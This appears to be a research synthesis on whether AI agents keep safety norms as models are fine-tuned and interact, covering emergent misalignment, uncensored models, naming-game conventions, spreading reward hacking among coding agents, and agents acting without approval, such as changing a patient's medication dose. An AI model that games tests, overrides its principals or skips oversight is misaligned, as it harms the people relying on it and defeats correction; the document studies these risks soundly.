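| GPT-4o mini, programming | 41% → 70% | 30% → 42% | 40% → 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, programming | 51% → 84% | 50% → 78% | 20% → 3% |

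All five models completed more harmful tasks after training, partly because they had become more capable. Qwen refused more often than before but still completed four times as many harmful tasks. Llama and Gemini lost most of their refusals. Hahm and colleagues restored many of these refusals without retraining, by having software add a short, automatically chosen opening to the agent's replies. An owner who wants a more cautious agent can therefore add that caution from outside the model.

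Changes outside the model can also make an agent less safe. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) tested skills, which are instructions people add to an agent for a kind of task, without retraining it. With harmless skills installed, all five models on all three benchmarks took more unsafe actions in response to harmful requests. Skills written by experts had this effect too.

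*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) provides the best evidence that caution can survive further training. Its experiments used 144 simulated tasks, most of them legitimate but risky. In one, a user asked for a larger dose of a patient's diabetes medicine without saying how much, and a Qwen model chose a dose itself and changed the record.

Plaut wanted to test whether training for helpfulness would make safe models unsafe, but all 19 open-weight models in the study were already fairly unsafe and usually acted at the first opportunity. Plaut therefore trained four of them to be safer, and then to be more helpful. On average, they kept 84% of the safety gain, measured against models trained only for helpfulness.

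This suggests that fine-tuning doesn't always reduce a model's caution. But both rounds of training used the same kind of task, so the models didn't have to apply their caution to unfamiliar tools, which is where the Qwen model in the simulated shop failed. Plaut also couldn't rule out that the helpfulness training was too weak. The poor starting scores matter at least as much for modified agents. An open-weight model that a firm builds on may have little caution to lose, because its original developer trained it mainly to refuse bad requests in conversation.

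### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can occasionally change a model's behavior in almost every area. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws. As expected, the model began writing flawed code, but it also said that AIs should enslave humans and suggested that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a set of selected questions, while the original model never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

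The broad malice that models develop after training on flawed code differs from a loss of refusals. Models trained on the flawed code usually still refused openly harmful requests, while models trained to comply with such requests didn't become broadly malicious. Training on secure code had no similar effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model learns the intent the examples seem to show as well as their content.

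Larger models can also lose alignment. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment fell after training on insecure code in all four model families tested, including a Qwen model with 397 billion weights.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, made the broadest comparison so far, with eight open-weight models and 13 sets of harmful or misleading training data. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, on subjects outside the training data. If r is how often a model misbehaves before training and r′ is how often it does so afterwards, the shift is

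(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A model whose rate of misbehavior rises from 20% to 60% has a shift of 0.5, because 60% is halfway from 20% to 100%.

Average shifts ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Six of the eight models stayed within 1.7 percentage points of their original scores on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions, so they could seem as good as ever to their owners. Part of Ministral's large shift may reflect lower ability, since it lost almost 7 points. Most models also gave more confused answers after training, which a partner might notice.

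The near-zero result for Qwen3.8 may not mean the model is unusually robust. Domingues and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, and in 48 of the model's 64 layers they left an important part unchanged. They also trained each model only once on each dataset, so another run might have given somewhat different numbers.

The most reassuring result for the pump maker is that training on correct answers to the same questions produced almost no shift, so ordinary purchasing records are unlikely to make its model malicious. Ten years of letters that bluff suppliers about rival quotes might be riskier, since deception rose at least slightly in all eight models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers found that a small amount of further training on correct answers suppressed the effect, even when those answers were about a different subject.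 But an owner has to discover the problem first, and checking that orders are correctly formatted won't reveal it.

### What descendants inherit on Hugging Face

Laboratory studies usually fine-tune a model once, but some lines of descent on Hugging Face are nearly 40 generations long. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* compared the labels and documentation of related models to see what changes across generations.

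Models from the same family had more in common than models picked at random. Most fine-tuned models kept their parent's licence and were meant for the same kind of task. The licence changed in 15% of 320,065 cases and the task in 23%. They also tended to list fewer languages than their parents, usually keeping English, and their documentation was about half as long.

Licences can contain rules of conduct. The licence for Google's Gemma models bans certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a modified version to pass on the terms. When the licence label on a Gemma descendant changed, it most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT, two permissive licences with no such conditions. Most other changes were also from stricter terms to looser ones, sometimes in breach of the original agreement. The researchers suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action. Some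 developers may also have filled in the form carelessly. A model runs just as well with the wrong licence, so its users don't have to notice the error.

This evidence concerns labels, not behaviour. A model can keep its parent's licence and lose its caution, or the reverse.

### Models without refusals on ordinary software

Some people deliberately remove models' refusals. 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, searched Hugging Face for material published between January 2024 and March 2026 and found 3,471 original models whose makers had removed safety training, along with 8,164 compressed copies, 547 blends with other models and 178 training datasets. An earlier search, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 such models among more than 700,000, or fewer than 2%. The two searches used different methods, so the difference between their counts doesn't measure growth.

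These models still work with ordinary software, and the compressed copies are in standard formats that people can run on their own computers. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended models of this kind, and 43% of them mentioned Ollama in their introductions. It classified a quarter of the applications as openly malicious, while the rest could have had legitimate uses. This evidence doesn't show how well the models call tools, and it probably leaves out models that didn't run, since people had little reason to copy them. But more than a thousand developers have dropped the original safety rules and kept the common formats, as we would expect if compatibility preserves only the formats.

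Bengio and colleagues note that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards from an open-weight model. Downloading a model whose safeguards someone else has already removed requires much less skill and incentive.

### Family resemblance

Modified agents may behave alike because they were built on related models, not because of the agents they deal with. Nearly all the popular agents in the AI Agent Index ran on three families of models, and models in the same family tend to behave similarly. If two purchasing agents both ask before placing large orders, they may have inherited the habit from the same base model.

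The two explanations predict different things as models move further from their bases.

| Models to compare | If ancestry keeps them alike | If partners keep them alike |
|---|---|---|
| Many generations from the same base | Both formats and conduct drift apart | Formats stay alike, while conduct that partners can't see drifts |
| From unrelated bases | Little resemblance | The same formats wherever they have to work together |
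| Never used with outside tools or agents | As alike as other relatives | Formats drift too |

As a rough calculation, suppose each round of fine-tuning has a 15% chance of changing a habit, the same rate as for licences. After five rounds, about 44% of descendants would still have it. If partners refused to deal with agents that lacked the habit, owners would restore it each time, and the share would stay close to 100% however many rounds there were.

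The evidence suggests that models share message formats because of their partners, or at least the programmers who connect the models, rather than because of common ancestry. Unrelated models answer requests sent through the same OpenAI-style interface, which they can't have inherited from a common ancestor. Formats vary more inside the server, where no partner sees them. NVIDIA's list has different formats for Llama 3 and Llama 4, and Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes two chat models that use different formats although both descend from Mistral-7B.

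The original model probably explains more about a fine-tuned model's conduct. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning helped predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. But Domingues and colleagues got quite different behaviour from the same model by changing the training data, so much of a model's behaviour can change in fine-tuning.

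In the Hugging Face family trees, two models fine-tuned from the same parent had more in common with each other than either had with the parent. Random changes to inherited traits would have produced the opposite, so something must be pushing descendants in the same direction. The cause may be shared tools rather than the agents they interact with. About 30% of derived models had documentation that described itself as automatically generated, which suggests that their developers used the same few fine-tuning tools. Such tools could also spread safe or unsafe defaults.

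So far, most people use models that are close to their base. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), only 7% of Hugging Face downloads were of models that had been modified at least twice. Most of today's agents have had little chance to drift, so their similarity is weak evidence that their partners keep them from drifting.

Researchers could separate the effect of ancestry from that of outside partners by testing models at different distances from the same base, both on tool calls and on whether they ask before irreversible actions. The tests should include models fine-tuned for writing stories, which don't have to work with outside partners. If those models lost the tool-call format while models of the same generation fine-tuned for purchasing kept it, ancestry couldn't explain the difference. If both groups stopped asking for permission at the same rate, partners weren't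 helping to preserve that norm.

Owners may slow the drift without meaning to. When a much better base model comes out, a firm has good reason to start again from that model instead of fine-tuning its old one again. Its agent then inherits whatever caution the new model's developer trained in, which could be greater or less than the old model's.

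## Do groups of AI agents form norms and keep them?

An agent's behaviour depends on the agents it deals with as well as on its weights and instructions. In laboratory games, groups of agents often agree on a common word without anyone telling them which to use. In other experiments, agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated nearly every time after software had accepted a teammate's cheat. The pump maker's agent could therefore pick up good or bad habits from other agents.

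### The naming game

Researchers often study how groups form conventions with the naming game, in which agents try to choose the same word as their partners. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had groups of 24 agents play it, with every agent in a group running on the same language model. Each round had four steps:

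1. Software picked two agents at random.
2. Each agent received a list of ten names and a record of its own last five rounds.
3. Each chose a name without seeing the other's choice.
4. If the names matched, both agents gained 100 points. Otherwise, both lost 50. The round then went into their records, and the oldest one dropped out.

The prompt quoted in *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) told each agent to maximise its own points. It didn't mention that the agent belonged to a group, and no agent saw what the group as a whole was choosing.

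Suppose a fraction p of an agent's recent partners chose the name M. If its next partner is similar, choosing M will earn it on average

100p − 50(1 − p) = 150p − 50

If three of the last five partners chose M, choosing M would earn the agent 40 points. Choosing a name that only one of them chose would lose it 20. The agent therefore does best by choosing the name its partners have chosen most often. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) found that this rule described the choices of Gemini agents better than a rule of repeating whatever had earned the agent most. When agents follow this rule, a name that gets slightly ahead by chance tends to gain more users, as one side of the road does on Arthur's island.

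The groups reliably settled on a single name, though not the same one every time. Some names won more often than others even when agents tested alone had shown no preference. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias. Its strength and direction depended on the model.

### Had the models seen the game before?

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models might only be reproducing their training data. When they gave a model the prompt, it identified the task as a coordination game, recommended repeating a choice that had worked, and predicted rapid agreement. They also thought the result was trivial, because the experiment's rules led agents to keep the last name that had produced a match.

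Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli answered in their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). An agent can't work out which of ten names to pick just from knowing that players usually agree. Every model they asked also misread the game, describing it as one against a single opponent. Against one opponent, it makes sense to stick with the first name that works. But in a group of 24, different pairs would first agree on different names, and if they all stuck to them, the group would never agree. A few agents that kept using a different name could also overturn an established one, which should not happen if the models were repeating a known outcome.

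The reply is convincing about the recited ending, but later work found another way training can help agents agree. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a similar game with 12 open-weight models, and ten of them formed conventions. With five models, agents matched in all of the first 20 rounds by choosing the first name in a list that every agent saw in the same order. When Bin Tareaf shuffled the list separately for each agent, these models needed 75 to 129 rounds to form a convention, instead of 50, the fewest the test could detect. A standard simulation without language models typically took far longer, at 2,076 rounds.

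The agents apparently started with a shared preference for certain names and negotiated the rest. That preference makes it easier for copies of one model to agree, but fine-tuning could change it.

### How many stubborn agents it takes

Researchers test whether a convention lasts by adding committed agents, which choose the same rival name whatever their partners do. These resemble modified agents whose owners have fixed one of their habits. In experiments with people, a committed minority overturned the convention once it made up between 21% and 25% of the group. This threshold is the equivalent of critical mass in a market.

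Bin Tareaf shows one run of one model in which six committed agents in a group of 24 converted the whole group to their convention within 162 rounds. This run is only an illustration. Across the full benchmark, Bin Tareaf could estimate a tipping point for seven of the 12 models. Two tipped when 20% of the group was committed and five needed 30% or more, so none was within the human range. The two that tipped at 20% only just missed it, since one agent is about 4% of such a group. Two other models kept their convention even when 40% of the group was committed to a different name.

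The committed agents' position in the network also matters. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents choosing between two words on a network where some agents had many more links than others. The median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3% when they had the most links, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they had the fewest links. A software firm that runs the most connected purchasing agents in an industry could therefore change a convention that many small firms together could not.

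The models' leanings can matter even more. In the Llama simulations where any two agents could meet, displacing the word the group tended to prefer took a median of 24% of agents, but displacing the other word took only 0.2%. A convention that runs against a model's leanings may therefore collapse when very few agents oppose it.

These tipping points probably apply better to message formats than to safety rules. Committed agents put pressure on the others because both sides lose points whenever their choices don't match. If the pump maker's agent skips its manager's approval, the supplier's agent loses nothing and has no reason to do the same. A committed agent also never switches, however many points it loses, whereas a firm would repair an agent whose orders kept failing.

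### Groups that agree and groups that split

In the original experiment, any agent could meet any other, but a business normally deals with a limited set of partners. Passaro and colleagues compared different patterns of links among 1,000 to 100,000 agents. Running a language model for every choice would have cost too much, so they used tables showing how likely each of four models was to choose either word after any given recent history.

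For three of the four models, groups agreed fastest when everyone could meet everyone and slowest when each agent had four neighbours. With four neighbours, agreement took up to twelve times as long for one model, but with 16 it never took more than 1.8 times as long. Fewer links occasionally helped groups agree. Llama agents choosing between "young" and "old" never agreed when everyone could meet, but always did when each had four fixed neighbours.

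A group can stay divided over names when its network is clustered. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert placed 16 Gemini agents on eight different networks, gave each agent three neighbours, and ran the game 432 times. In the more clustered and centralised networks, neighbours eventually chose the same name in about nine rounds out of ten, but the group often kept several names. When agents remembered their last ten rounds, groups on these networks settled in about 190 rounds, compared with 615 on the others, but they settled on more names.

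Agents that linked separate clusters matched least often. An exporter's agent would be in the same position if it dealt with two industries that each had their own order format. The result fits the economic theory of clusters of firms.

Larger groups are more predictable. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found that above a certain size, all groups that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the pair of words. The chosen word could also differ between models. When the choice was between "her" and "his", groups based on Qwen and Phi leaned towards "her" and those based on GPT-4o and Llama towards "his", although individual agents started with nearly identical preferences. Two industries that use different models could therefore drift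 towards different conventions even if their agents look much the same when tested alone.

### Groups of different or modified agents

Each group in these naming games consisted of copies of a single model. *Indirect tipping* (2026) also used single-model groups, testing four open-weight models separately. The pump maker's agent, however, would meet agents built on several models, some of them fine-tuned.

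Mehdizadeh and Hilbert checked whether other models would have made the same choices by showing two of them 240 histories from their games and asking what to choose next. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the same name as Gemini in 95% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 94%. Mixed groups might therefore agree quite easily once there is a history to follow, although these models never played together.

Agents have more trouble agreeing when they have no shared history. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents coordinating with unfamiliar partners, including some built on different models. Irrelevant wording influenced the agents' choices, and they tended to justify whatever convention they had picked as the only natural one. These results are a good reason to publish a protocol instead of leaving agents to work one out.

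Changes outside the model can also affect whether a group agrees and how quickly. When Bin Tareaf presented the agents' character descriptions as a table instead of a sentence, groups based on Phi-3 went from forming a convention in 90% of runs to never forming one. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), making the models' answers more random slowed agreement among Llama agents but sped it up among Phi-3 agents. Owners often change such settings, though in these experiments every agent in a group got the same change.

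The most useful experiment would mix fine-tuned agents with unmodified ones, but nobody appears to have published one. A fine-tuned agent that still responds to its partners' choices should adapt, because it loses points when it doesn't match them. If training has made it ignore those choices, it will act like a committed agent. Researchers could replace a growing number of the 24 agents with fine-tuned versions and see when the convention breaks down. They would also need to include a rule that agents can break without their partners noticing, since a shared word tests only agreement that partners notice.

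### From words to safety rules

The naming game shows that agents can settle on a shared format without a central authority. But a shared name is a convention, and both agents learn immediately whether they chose the same one. Many safety rules are cooperative norms, and agents may not be able to check whether their partners follow them.

Anagnou and Salge also object that the experimenters rewarded matching and told agents to maximise their points, so it is not surprising that conventions formed. A real purchasing agent would have no such score. Its owner might tell it to bargain for a low price, but it might also be inclined to help the agent on the other side. Its training and instructions would influence which goal it put first, and a game with fixed scores can't show this.

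One proposed way to test what keeps a behaviour going is to remove the agents' power to reward or punish one another. If the behaviour stops, the group was maintaining it. If it continues, it may come from training, or the group may have maintained it earlier. For example, if the pump maker's agent keeps asking its manager for approval even when no supplier could know or care, that habit is not evidence that network effects preserve safety rules.

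### Games in which defecting pays

Some experiments do give agents an incentive to break the rule. Bin Tareaf had pairs of agents play a prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds. Each agent got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got nothing. The results for eight of the 12 models appear below, alongside those from the naming game.

| Model | Naming games that produced a convention | Committed share that overturned it | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma |
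|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 100% | 20% | 95% |
| Qwen3 14B | 100% | 40% | 85% |
| Qwen3 8B | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | More than 40% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 90% | More than 40% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | No convention | 94% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 0% | No convention | 7% |

A model's success in one game poorly predicted its success in the other. Qwen3 4B always formed a convention but never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, while Llama 3.1 did almost the reverse. When Bin Tareaf gave the agents a self-interested character, Llama 3.1 went from never forming a convention to always forming one. With the same change, Gemma 2 and Qwen3 8B, which had cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma, stopped cooperating entirely. These results are consistent with self-interest supporting conventions and undermining cooperative norms.

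Ten of the 12 models cooperated in at least 73% of rounds, well above the 20% to 50% usual in experiments with people. But listing the same two actions in the opposite order cut cooperation by 58 percentage points for Qwen3 14B, and asking Qwen3 8B to reason step by step before answering cut it by 99 points. An owner could make either change without intending to affect how the agent behaves.

Punishment did not reliably help. In another game, four agents each received 20 points per round and could put some into a common pool. Each point in the pool gave all four agents 0.4 points, so the contributor lost 0.6 and the other three gained 1.2 in total. In one version, agents could also give up a point to take three from another agent. This option raises contributions among people, but it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that Bin Tareaf could compare. Contributions fell furthest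 in the models that punished most. If larger models react in the same way, suppliers' agents could worsen bad conduct by penalising it. Bin Tareaf tested only models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so these results may not apply to leading models.

### Cheating that spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave leading models a more realistic chance to cheat, in 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting its flaws instead of doing the task. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. Their instructions were not to write code just to satisfy particular tests, and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified.

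Seven percent of the agents that worked alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each member's code. Software labelled code "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheating code labelled "accepted", 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Part of the effect came from the instructions. An agent with no teammates cheated in 44% of cases when it read that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In a later experiment, seeing one accepted cheat in the record also raised the rate, from 44% to 96% for the main model, gpt-5.6-luna, and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1.

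Agents seem to have copied accepted cheats partly because they took the label as permission. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents were also told that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Rejection offered limited protection, perhaps because the record still showed agents how to cheat. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record cheated.

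Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see its six neighbours' latest code, unlabelled. One planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, the overall share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but on a second problem none of the 3,055 agents cheated. How far cheating spreads depends on the task, and all of these tasks were programming problems with a faulty test.

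Other agents can also discourage cheating. When 64 planted honest agents posted warnings in the networks, cheating on the first problem reached 12% instead of 30%. Warnings were much less effective once the software had accepted a cheat. In a team experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the record labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label.

Agents' behavior depends heavily on the model. In all 84 cases where Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. But Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting. Most of Vaid's experiments used only gpt-5.6-luna.

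The cheating code is worrying for agents on a shared protocol because it was fully compatible. It had the right format, ran, and passed the check. No one had modified the agents either, and their weights stayed fixed throughout. If several of the pump maker's agents shared a log of past orders that included orders suppliers had accepted without a manager's approval, the agents might learn to skip approval in the same way.

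### Warnings on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, lets researchers observe agents outside the laboratory. Its agents have many different owners, and some have individual character descriptions, so they resemble a population of modified agents more than 24 copies of one model do.

Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, analysed 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments. They classified 18.4% of the posts as encouraging some action. Comments on these posts were more likely than comments on other posts to warn against unsafe or risky behaviour. They see this as a sign that agents can regulate one another without human moderators.

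Manik and Wang's evidence is weak. They used software that counted a post as encouraging action if it contained words such as "use", "run" or "must", so a harmless recipe would count. The software identified warnings by phrases such as "risky" and "don't do this", which are likely to be more common in any discussion of instructions. Most comments were neutral, and agents endorsed posts more often than they warned against them. Manik and Wang also did not know whether any agent followed the instructions or heeded the warnings.

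Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, studied about 148,000 Moltbook agents over the network's first month. In 69% of the 189 larger communities, they found recurring kinds of post that an AI judge considered a clear norm. The network was also flooded with posts for creating and trading digital tokens, which made up 57% of all posts. Each contained a short piece of code in a standard format, so the spammers followed a protocol, as email spammers do. In communities devoted to other subjects, 305 of 886 posts discussing the flood complained about it.

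Feng and colleagues counted complaints, which take little effort to make, but didn't test whether they changed anyone's behaviour. Nearly two-thirds of all posts got no comments, and replies to replies were rare, so most agents had little chance to influence each other. Anagnou and Salge warn that agents may apologise and promise to change but not change, and recommend measuring what agents do instead of what they say. An agent that tells others not to run unknown code may still run it on its owner's computer, where nobody on Moltbook would see it.

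## Does automatic translation weaken the pressure to conform?

A firm that leaves a common format loses its partners only if nobody can translate between that format and the new one. Language models translate well, and they can also write ordinary programs to do the translating. If the pump maker could adopt a private order format and still reach nearly all of its 300 suppliers, compatibility pressure would do little to keep its agent on the common format.

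### What an adapter saves

Economists studied adapters long before language models could write them. Farrell and Saloner (1992), in *Converters, Compatibility, and the Control of Interfaces*, examined markets in which adapters make rival technologies partly compatible. Adapters fit easily into the earlier example, in which a firm gets 10 units of value from 100 partners on standard A and would gain 3 units from the better design of standard B. Let q be the fraction of a partner's value that survives translation, from 0 for a useless adapter to 1 for a perfect one. A firm that moves to B alone then loses

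(1 − q) × 10

An adapter with a q of 0.9 cuts the loss from 10 units to 1. With the 3 units from B, the firm is 2 units better off without having to persuade anyone to join it.

The adapter also lowers B's critical mass, which is 35 partners without it. If users of both standards have the adapter, the critical mass is 50 − 15 / (1 − q). The results below exclude switching costs and the adapter's price.

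| Adapter quality (q) | Loss for a firm that leaves alone | Result with a gain of 3 | Critical mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7 worse | 35 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 worse | 20 |
| 0.7 | 3 | No change | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2 better | None needed |

Making it easier to leave can harm the partners who stay. Farrell and Saloner found that markets without adapters are often inefficient, but adapters can make them worse. Suppose B is only 1.5 units better for one firm. Without an adapter, the firm stays on A. With an adapter whose q is 0.9, it leaves and gains 0.5 units. Its 100 partners now deal with it through translation and lose 1 unit between them, but the firm has no reason to count their loss.

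Farrell and Saloner also found that the only supplier of a technology may want to make conversion expensive. Farrell and Simcoe give the example of Atari, which developed a converter so that its customers could play Nintendo's video games. Nintendo had put an encryption chip in each new game and used its rights over the chip to stop Atari. However, *Compatibility and Proprietary Standards* models rival firms that can negotiate over converters, and finds that they agree to offer cheap ones unless network effects are very large.

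Between 2003 and 2006, cameras and phones used six incompatible kinds of memory card, but a cheap reader could copy files from several of them to a computer. *Standards Competition in the Presence of Digital Conversion Technology* (Liu, Kemerer and colleagues) analysed monthly prices and sales of the cards. When few people had readers, a 1% increase in the number of cards already sold in a format raised that format's price by about $0.81. When many people had readers, this effect almost disappeared. The market also became less concentrated as readers spread.

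The researchers caution that card readers may only have delayed the dominance of a single format, and SD cards later displaced most of their rivals. Copying a photo is also easier than translating an order, because a card reader can copy the photo without interpreting it.

### The case that agents end lock-in

Samuele Marro and Philip Torr's *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* argues that agents can act as adapters for almost everything. They greatly reduce the work of connecting to an API, an interface through which programs use a service. A model can read two services' documentation, work out which fields correspond, and write code that converts one format into the other. The code can then run without the model.

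Marro and Torr also observe that a sufficiently advanced agent can do anything on a computer that a person can. A company with no interface for programs usually has a website, and an agent can click through it. On WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, the best agents completed 8.87% of tasks in March 2023 and 71.6% in January 2026, compared with 78.24% for people. Models have improved considerably since then.

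If any two services can exchange data through an agent, a large platform can no longer keep customers by making it hard to leave. A small company could connect to the platform without the platform's help, and customers could use a rival without losing their files or contacts.

Marro and Torr answer four objections. The first is that laws should require open interfaces instead. Marro and Torr agree that laws are necessary but expect them to arrive slowly, and think agents can help in the meantime. The second is that formally defined vocabularies would be better than improvised translations. Marro and Torr would use these vocabularies where they exist and let models fill the gaps. The third is security, for which they propose signed permissions, isolated environments for running agents, and constant monitoring. The fourth is that platforms may lose advertising revenue while paying to serve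 automated visitors, so they accept that agents should respect fees and limits on traffic. This last answer concedes quite a lot, since a platform could set its fees high enough to keep a rival's agents out.

Marro and Torr admit other risks too. An adapter can corrupt data without anyone noticing, a malicious web page can trick an agent into revealing a password, and companies may come to depend on generated code that nobody has reviewed. Lock-in could also return in a new form if most people reached other services through a few companies' agents. Marro and Torr therefore still want open protocols such as MCP and A2A, with adapters between them in case the standards split.

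### Agents that write their own protocols

Agents could also agree on formats among themselves. Marro, La Malfa and colleagues (2024), in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models*, designed a system called Agora in which agents start in ordinary language and switch to a fixed format when they exchange the same kind of message often. In one demonstration, a tour company's agent needed forecasts from a weather service's agent:

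1. The tour agent asked in English for the weather in London on a certain date, and the weather agent replied in English.
2. As the cost of these exchanges added up, the tour agent checked whether the weather agent already supported a suitable protocol, and found none.
3. The two agents negotiated one. A request would contain a place and a date, and a reply would contain the temperature in Celsius, the rainfall in millimetres and one of four weather conditions.
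4. They recorded the agreement in a protocol document, a plain-text description identified by its hash, a code computed from the text.
5. Each agent wrote a small program to handle its side, so neither needed its language model for later messages.

Negotiating the protocol and writing the programs cost $0.043, while an exchange in English cost $0.020 on average. The protocol therefore paid for itself by the third exchange. Other agents could download the document and use the same protocol without approval from a central body.

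In a larger demonstration, 100 agents built on three different models handled 1,000 requests, such as ordering food or booking hotel rooms. The total cost was $7.67 with Agora and $36.23 with natural language alone. As the agents shared their documents, they converged on common protocols for particular tasks.

These agents could have kept writing in English, but they settled on fixed formats because those were cheaper and less ambiguous. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), a comparison of agent protocols, notes that Agora keeps natural language for new or one-off tasks. The agents also had to share Agora's own message format, which gives the protocol's hash, the message contents and at least one place to download the protocol document. Translation therefore replaced a single detailed standard with a very simple shared format and many local agreements.

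The Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP) relies on ordinary language more permanently. Ecma International, which also standardises JavaScript, published it in December 2025. Xing, Topaloglu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Natural Language Interaction Protocol and Standard for AI Agents* that a sender puts its message in a simple envelope that states the kind of content and, for text, the language. A model at the other end translates the text into the form the receiver's software uses. The pump maker could reorganise its order database without telling its suppliers, and their agents could still read its messages.

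Xing and colleagues warn of semantic drift, in which translation loses or changes the meaning of a message. They suggest adding labels, for instance to mark one address as the pick-up point and another as the destination. But once partners rely on a label, they have to agree on what it means, which restores part of the shared format.

There is little evidence yet of how much people use NLIP. The agent toolkit AG2 added support for it in April 2026. Developers download AG2 more than a million times a month, but most of them may never use this feature. In a test on two computers, NLIP handled coordination messages 8.4 to 9.6 times faster than A2A's standard software, but the test left out the time language models spend reading and writing the messages, which would make up most of the time needed for translation.

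### Agents that exchange internal states

Some agents can communicate without text. A language model turns the text it reads into long lists of numbers and stores some of them in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to process the same text again. One agent can pass its cache to another, which then continues as if it had processed the text itself.

In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) built teams of agents that worked this way, with only the last agent writing an answer in words. Across nine benchmarks in mathematics, science, common sense and programming, these teams were up to 14.6% more accurate than single agents or teams that exchanged text. They also produced 70.8% to 83.7% fewer tokens and finished about four times faster.

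This method depends on compatible models. *KVMARK* (2026) explains that a cache fits directly when both agents share an architecture, and *Agent Primitives* (2026) used the same model for all its agents so that they could use each other's caches. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) converts caches between different models and reports better results than text exchange, but the conversion requires access to the inner workings of both models.

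A fine-tuned copy keeps its parent's architecture, so a cache would still fit. But its weights have changed, so the same numbers might represent something different in the copy. Compatibility pressure could therefore apply to weights too, giving agents that exchanged internal states a new reason to stay close to a common base model.

That pressure would probably apply mostly within companies. In Zou and colleagues' method, the cache covers everything the agent has read, so a purchasing agent would pass its supplier a record of its own instructions, perhaps including the highest price it may pay. Earlier research also mostly dealt with agents that cooperate, according to *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026), and a supplier's agent may not. Liu's survey of 18 methods, *Beyond tokens* (2026), recommends internal states for closely linked agents, and natural language where different organisations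 communicate or people need oversight. People can't read a cache without special tools, so a company that switched to sharing caches would find it harder to see whether its agents were following its rules.

### What translation costs

A translator that gets 99% of orders right may seem to have a q of 0.99, but its mistakes can cost far more than a correct order earns. Suppose a correct order is worth 1 unit and a wrong one loses 50, because the pump maker receives 400 boxes of bearings instead of 400 pieces. The average value of an order is then

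0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 50 = 0.49

If q is 0.49, a firm that switched from standard A to B on its own would lose 5.1 units and gain only 3. The risk is greatest when a model translates each message from scratch. If the model writes a conversion program instead, the firm can test it before sending real orders.

Computing cost is a weaker objection. At the average price in Agora's weather demonstration, a million exchanges in English would cost $20,000, but a generated program can do the same work for very little. Someone still has to repair that program when a supplier changes its format. Farrell and Simcoe think a common standard may work better than converters for heavily used connections. They mention that drivers, the programs that translate between a computer and devices such as printers, are reputed to be the most common cause of system failures.

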